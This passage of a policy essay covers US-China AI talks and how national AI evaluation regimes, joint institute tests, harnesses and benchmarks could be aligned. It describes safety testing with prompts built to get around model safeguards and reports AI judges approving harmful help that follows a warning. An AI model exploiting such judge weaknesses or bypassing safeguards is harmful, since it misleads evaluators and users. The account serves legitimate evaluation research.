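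The theory of conflicting interests predicts this for a country with a large market. But China's behaviour also shows that a government can cooperate on some standards and compete on others. China accepted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, since a management procedure does not reduce its political control. It wrote its own tests for generative AI because no international body would have included the Communist Party's restrictions on speech. Chinese guidance on AI safety also discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, which are among the main risks covered by the European code and California's law. Agreement on those subjects would not require either side to change its views on censorship.

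### The talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026, the two countries held the first round of a new dialogue, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".

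Differences in terminology are much easier to reconcile than differences over what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government must first require its own big AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California's incident reports go to the state, and no general federal law requires developers to report such incidents to the federal government. The US government could therefore promise to notify China of an incident but first learn of it from the press.

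Chinese negotiators apparently see the same problem. 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved and reported three possible topics for the November China-US AI dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was a shared way to classify risks, including what makes one "major". The second was the incident channel, with rules on what to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country doesn't report. The third was a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI governance. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the account that California could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready.

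Bessent described a similar but vaguer agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and added that their interests would not always coincide. Exchanging methods is a much smaller step than accepting each other's test results, but the EU and the United States also had to study each other's inspectorates before they could rely on them.

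Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Trump's tone had changed since September, when he resisted new curbs while Xi urged safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

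The clearest result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. The two governments have yet to define a major operation or say how much human involvement is enough, so their shared principle is not a standard by the definition used here.

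China and the United States set the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the talks from how the governments warn each other about accidents to the content of national rules.

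Competition could still interrupt the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

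Other governments are also making bilateral arrangements. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that China and Australia agreed in November to hold a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use. European states also began with bilateral treaties when they connected their telegraphs, and took about fifteen years to reach a common convention. But a dialogue is a weaker start than a telegraph treaty because it contains no rules that a later agreement could copy.

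### Early choices and different aims

The compute thresholds and reporting deadlines mostly reflect how early they were set. Legislators had to choose numbers before anyone had much experience with them, and there is no deep reason why a report should be due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. These numbers are easy to change. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

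Even so, a change in the threshold could expose a disagreement about aims. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer automatically face the duties for systemic risk. People who think such a model is dangerous would object, even if the rule were easy to rewrite. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, smaller developers would object that such models are not dangerous enough to justify the added duties.

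Disagreement about aims is clearer in what a government may do before a release. China's authorities review a generative AI service before the public can use it. The European code asks developers to send the Commission a safety report by the time of release, normally after testing by outside evaluators, but they do not need a licence. California requires developers to publish information and generally lets them decide whether to release. A common reporting form would not settle how much power each government should have over that decision.

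The differences between national rules on political content are almost entirely due to governments' different aims. China restricted political speech on the Internet long before it regulated chatbots, and would probably have done the same with AI even if every other country had waited to legislate. An earlier international agreement might have set a common compute threshold, but it seems unlikely that countries would have agreed on which questions a model must refuse to answer.

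## What would make AI evaluation regimes hard to change?

A country's evaluation regime is the set of tests, thresholds, access rules, evaluators and legal consequences by which it judges AI systems. Some of these are computer files that an engineer can replace in an afternoon, but others depend on contracts, careers and legislation. If two countries build separate regimes and later want a common one, they will have to change several of these parts at once, and changing the tests may be only a small part of the work.

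No country has yet converted a mature AI evaluation regime, so the ratings below are judgements. The conversion costs assume that a country has used each part for several years.

| Part | Conversion cost | Network effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | Low to medium | Strong | Copies are free, but staff must rewrite old tests; with a shared program, each country can run the others' tests |
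| Test items | Low | Weak, or negative for secret items | Evaluators replace items often anyway, and every new user may leak them |
| Method and budget for drawing out a model's abilities | Low for new tests | Strong | Countries can compare scores only if their methods match |
| Thresholds | Low at first, medium once companies plan around them | Medium | A shared threshold puts each model in the same class everywhere |
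| Access to models | High | Medium | Each government negotiates with each developer |
| Accredited evaluators | High | Strong if countries accept one another's | Evaluators train staff for the existing tests and may lobby to keep them |
| References in law | High | Weak | Amending a statute takes a legislature, and the statute works at home whatever other countries cite |
| Record of past results | High, sometimes impossible to convert | Strong | Somebody has to test old models again, and developers may have withdrawn them |

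Starting with separate national standards does the most harm where countries would gain from sharing but could not easily change what they have, as with evaluators and past results. Laws are also hard to change, but two countries can cite different documents without trouble if both require the same test.

### Three joint tests

Government testing bodies have already tried to measure the same models together. They belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)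 lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, Meta's openly downloadable model. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but the American institute got a score of 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the institutes compared code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted answers from the model's text differently and let the model write different amounts. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, because more than 60 percent of the errors it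 had first counted against the model had come from its own test.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, there was no such fault to correct. The British institute gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked the model to reason first, spent longer refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. To settle on one score, all three would have had to agree on how much help to give the model.

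Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes newly translated over 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The prompts asked for help with crimes, copyright violations or invasions of privacy, or were designed to get around the models' safeguards. Another AI model judged each answer, and people checked its verdicts. The people disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. The judge often approved answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

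Translation could also change what an item tested. One prompt on intellectual property concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. Helping someone copy the poem would therefore be illegal in Britain but not in Canada, even if the prompt was translated accurately.

### Agents and the settings that mattered

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of private information. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46 percent of cases and the other in about 23 percent. The verdicts of two judge models differed from people's in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language. People also disagreed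 with each other, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The designers of a common test cannot avoid such a question, and countries with different privacy laws may answer it differently.

The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of the exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles from two collections, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. More randomness in the output made one model worse. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since the better model solved about two-thirds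 of the easier collection and about a tenth of the harder one.

How the testers counted successes could also matter. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had 39 such puzzles. A country that counts a puzzle as solved after one success in ten attempts will therefore report a much higher score than a country that averages all ten.

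If these results held generally, countries could align a few important settings and leave the rest alone. But the models were fairly weak, and Seah and colleagues warn that more capable ones may make better use of a larger budget. Some failures also came from faulty puzzles. One gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two countries that used this puzzle in the same way would have agreed on the wrong score.

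### Comparable scores and highest scores

The program around a model, called a harness, can affect its score far more than the settings in that exercise. The harness gives the model its task, tracks its progress and passes on its actions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. If a law required a licence for any model that scored at least 80 percent, GPT-6 Astra would need one only if it were tested with the second harness.

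Both scores are useful. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, because the standard harness does not depend on who made the model. A regulator worried about misuse needs the higher score, since a criminal will use whatever harness works best. But evaluators cannot find a model's highest score if a common standard limits how much help they may give it. Countries could require both figures, one from a fixed harness and one from the evaluator's best effort. Only the first would be strictly comparable, because the second would depend on the evaluator's skill.

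The network's first joint guidance covers both how to keep results comparable and how to improve the method until it shows what a model can do, but it sets no thresholds. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates the guidance to 24 July 2026 and says it is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

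NAAIMES (2026) says the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated tests. CAISI, the American testing centre, had only recently released that document as a draft for public comment when NIST (2026) described the network's discussions in February. The American draft became a template for ten members in about half a year, much as the Austro-German telegraph convention became a template for its western rival. In the same February statement, NIST said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so even technical guidance on testing can involve the kind of contest that divided colour television.

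### Shared software and secret tests

The pilot ran its tests on two programs, Singapore's Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect. Inspect is free for anyone to use and change, and a shared program of this kind works as a hub between institutes. It separates a test into the questions, the method of getting answers and the rule for scoring them, so an institute can keep another's questions and substitute its own scoring rule. In the hacking exercise, the British institute suggested code to translate different companies' formats for messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. The testers also used a version of one puzzle collection that CAISI had prepared.

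Moving to such a program later is tedious but feasible. If an institute has 200 tests in another program and an engineer needs two days to convert each, the conversion would take one person 400 working days, or less than two years. The institute would also have to check that the converted tests gave the same results.

Keeping more than one program has some value. In the pilot, the institutes discovered Singapore's faulty score because the other two had run the test separately and got different results. If all three had used the same faulty code, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had reason to look for a mistake. Countries that adopt a single program could preserve this check by having somebody repeat important tests with another.

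Sharing the test questions is harder. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, says evaluators should share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. But as UK AISI explains, the Canadian institute would withhold sensitive details of tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and insights into how to get round a model's safeguards. Publishing them could help attackers. The questions could also end up in a model's training data, and a high score might then show only that the model had seen them before.

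These are the tests governments most need for dangerous models, but the joint exercises relied largely on public collections, so they provide little evidence of how well countries could share secret tests. Countries could still compare secret tests by running them on the same open models. Suppose four models score 20, 35, 50 and 70 percent on one institute's biology test, and 30, 45, 60 and 80 percent on another's. The second test seems to be about 10 points easier, so each institute can make some use of the other's next result. If the gaps varied widely, each would have to run its own test. Four models are too few to establish a reliable pattern, and a new kind of model might not fit it.

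### Testing old models again

A regime also accumulates results, and changing the method can make them useless for comparison with later ones. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem with its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, moved from its own software to Inspect and retested older models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, while GPT-4's fell from about 5 minutes to 3.5.

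No single conversion factor could have turned the old figures into the new ones. Scaling GPT-4's old figure by the same ratio as GPT-5's would give about 8 minutes, more than twice what METR measured. Text in an old national code can be converted to Unicode with just a table, but converting an old test result may require a new test.

METR could do this because it still had access to the older models. If a developer stops offering a closed model, evaluators may have no way to test it again. Evaluators can keep copies of open models and use them as fixed points for comparing an old method with a new one. They can also keep complete records. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical assumptions without changing the tasks, and this lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

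Losing old results matters most if the law refers to them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments that a system is safe because it is no worse than an existing one. A regulator that accepts such arguments needs comparable results for both systems. If the older model can no longer be tested, the regulator has to keep using the old test or give up the comparison.

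But some old results are worth little, so a country that gives up a record of them loses less than the record's size suggests. In the third joint exercise, the Canadian institute found that agents working in Farsi sometimes did less harm because they could not operate the tools properly. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

### Tests that soon go out of date

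Most test items may not last long enough to cause lock-in. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI's audit found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A country that had made this set central to its regime would have had to replace it after eighteen months.

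Two of the three collections in the network's pilot were probably already too easy for leading models when the institutes used them. Evaluators who must write new tests every year or two have repeated chances to write them together, whereas mobile operators had a chance to coordinate only once in each generation of networks.

But a new test has to fit the rest of the regime, as a replacement rail has to fit the old track. If a country's threshold is 50 percent on a certain test, its evaluators will want the next version to be equally difficult so that the threshold keeps its meaning. They will compare the new questions with the old ones and discard any that are too hard or too easy. The country will therefore still be using the same national scale after five replacements, even if none of the original questions remain.

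Laws and institutions do not change automatically when a test becomes outdated. Suppose a statute requires special safeguards for any model that scores above 80 percent on a named test. Once the questions leak, nearly every new model may score above 80 percent, and the legislature has to amend the statute or leave it applying to harmless models. An accredited laboratory that has trained fifty people to run the test will have a reason to oppose abolishing it, and the laboratory's customers may prefer the familiar test, as many makers of security products did after the Common Criteria appeared.

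The institutions are still young enough to change direction. The testing bodies' network dropped "safety" from its name after about a year and, as UK AISI put it, refocused on the science behind AI evaluation. Its members could do this without closing a large accreditation industry because none existed yet.

### The case for waiting

If tests go out of date so fast, an early international standard may go out of date with them. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a June 2025 Oxford paper, Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" matters such as management procedures. Under their proposal, AI institutes and industry groups would write the detailed specifications for newer problems, including how to test the latest models, in partnership with the formal bodies.

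Speed is one of Roberts and Ziosi's main reasons. They report that ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. If a committee had started turning SWE-bench Verified into a standard on the day of its release, it would have finished in about the month OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, at the earliest. ISO and its partners have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to control the result.

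They also doubt that AI companies need common standards as railways do, since one company's model seldom has to work with another's. This weakens the network effect among developers and gives them less reason to spend time on standards committees. Some of the 50 experts they interviewed said OpenAI was largely absent from standards work. But regulators need common methods if they want to use one another's test results.

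The interviews concerned standards for fairness in language models, and the two researchers do not claim that this case represents all of AI. Fairness is unusually difficult for a technical committee because countries disagree about what it means. There is less disagreement of this kind over tests of whether a model can break into a computer. However, hacking tools and methods change quickly, so the argument about speed may apply more strongly to those tests.

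The EU's INSPIRE Directive shows how technical details that governments settle early can fit later technology poorly. The EU adopted it in 2007 so that members could combine their environmental data, and designed its rules for fixed datasets. Faveri and colleagues describe how those rules later clashed with sensors that report continuously. The Netherlands had to build expensive connections between air-quality systems, and the required data format did not suit machine-learning models. They also report that a European Parliament evaluation criticised the directive's detailed rules for describing data because they discouraged private companies from taking part.

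They contrast this with the Internet's basic protocols, which engineers developed by testing working programs. These protocols beat a rival design that came from a slower, more formal international process. In AI testing, this would favour letting several institutes try different methods before anyone makes one compulsory.

Neither example gives a full account of costs. Faveri and colleagues do not estimate what European countries would have spent if each had kept its own environmental data format, so INSPIRE may have been better than no common rules. But INSPIRE does show that a common standard can become hard to correct, just as a recognition agreement can.

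### What countries could settle early

The parts of INSPIRE that aged badly were mostly technical details, and governments can agree on other things first, such as what basic terms mean. Lee and colleagues observe that organisations use the same words for different safety claims, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's.

Countries that define failure differently can give the same agent very different scores. Suppose an agent refuses all 100 tasks in a test, of which 60 are harmful and 40 are harmless. Under the definitions in the third joint exercise, refusing a harmless task counts as a failure, so the agent scores 60 percent. A country that counts only harmful actions as failures would give it 100 percent. If both countries call their figure the "safety pass rate", a regulator who compares the two may wrongly conclude that the agent behaved better in the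 second country. Agreeing on a definition now would take a few meetings, whereas agreeing later might require each country to reclassify thousands of old results.

A common reporting format can let countries compare results while keeping different methods. In the third exercise, analysts estimated how the agents would have done with fewer tokens without running the tests again. Their records showed how many tokens each attempt had used, so they counted an attempt as a success under a smaller limit only if it had succeeded within that limit. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 puzzles with a limit of 5 million tokens each, and 32 of those solutions took less than 1 million. A country with a 1-million limit can read the result as 32 percent. Results from a test with a 1-million limit can't be converted to the larger limit, because the records don't show what would have happened next. Converted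 scores may also be inaccurate if an agent knows its limit, because it may behave differently under a different one.

It would therefore help if evaluators recorded the exact model version, the harness, the number of attempts, the number of tokens used in each attempt and the scoring rule, and kept the full transcripts where security allowed. A fixed list of fields could also become outdated, but adding a field is much easier than recovering information that nobody saved. A form written for the 2024 pilot, which tested answers to questions, would probably have had no field for an agent's use of tools.

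Terms of access are the hardest of these to agree on and perhaps the hardest to change later. If ten governments each sign a separate agreement with each of six developers, there will be 60 agreements. If all of them forbid governments to share test results with their partners, countries that later want mutual recognition will need to renegotiate all 60, and any developer can hold out. A clause that allows sharing under agreed security rules would take little extra work to include at the start.

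Developers have reason to resist such a clause because test results can reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in their products. Governments may also want to keep their findings about dangerous abilities secret. The network's pilot, language tests and hacking tests all used models that anyone could download, so its members have not yet shown in a joint exercise that they can pool results from confidential access.
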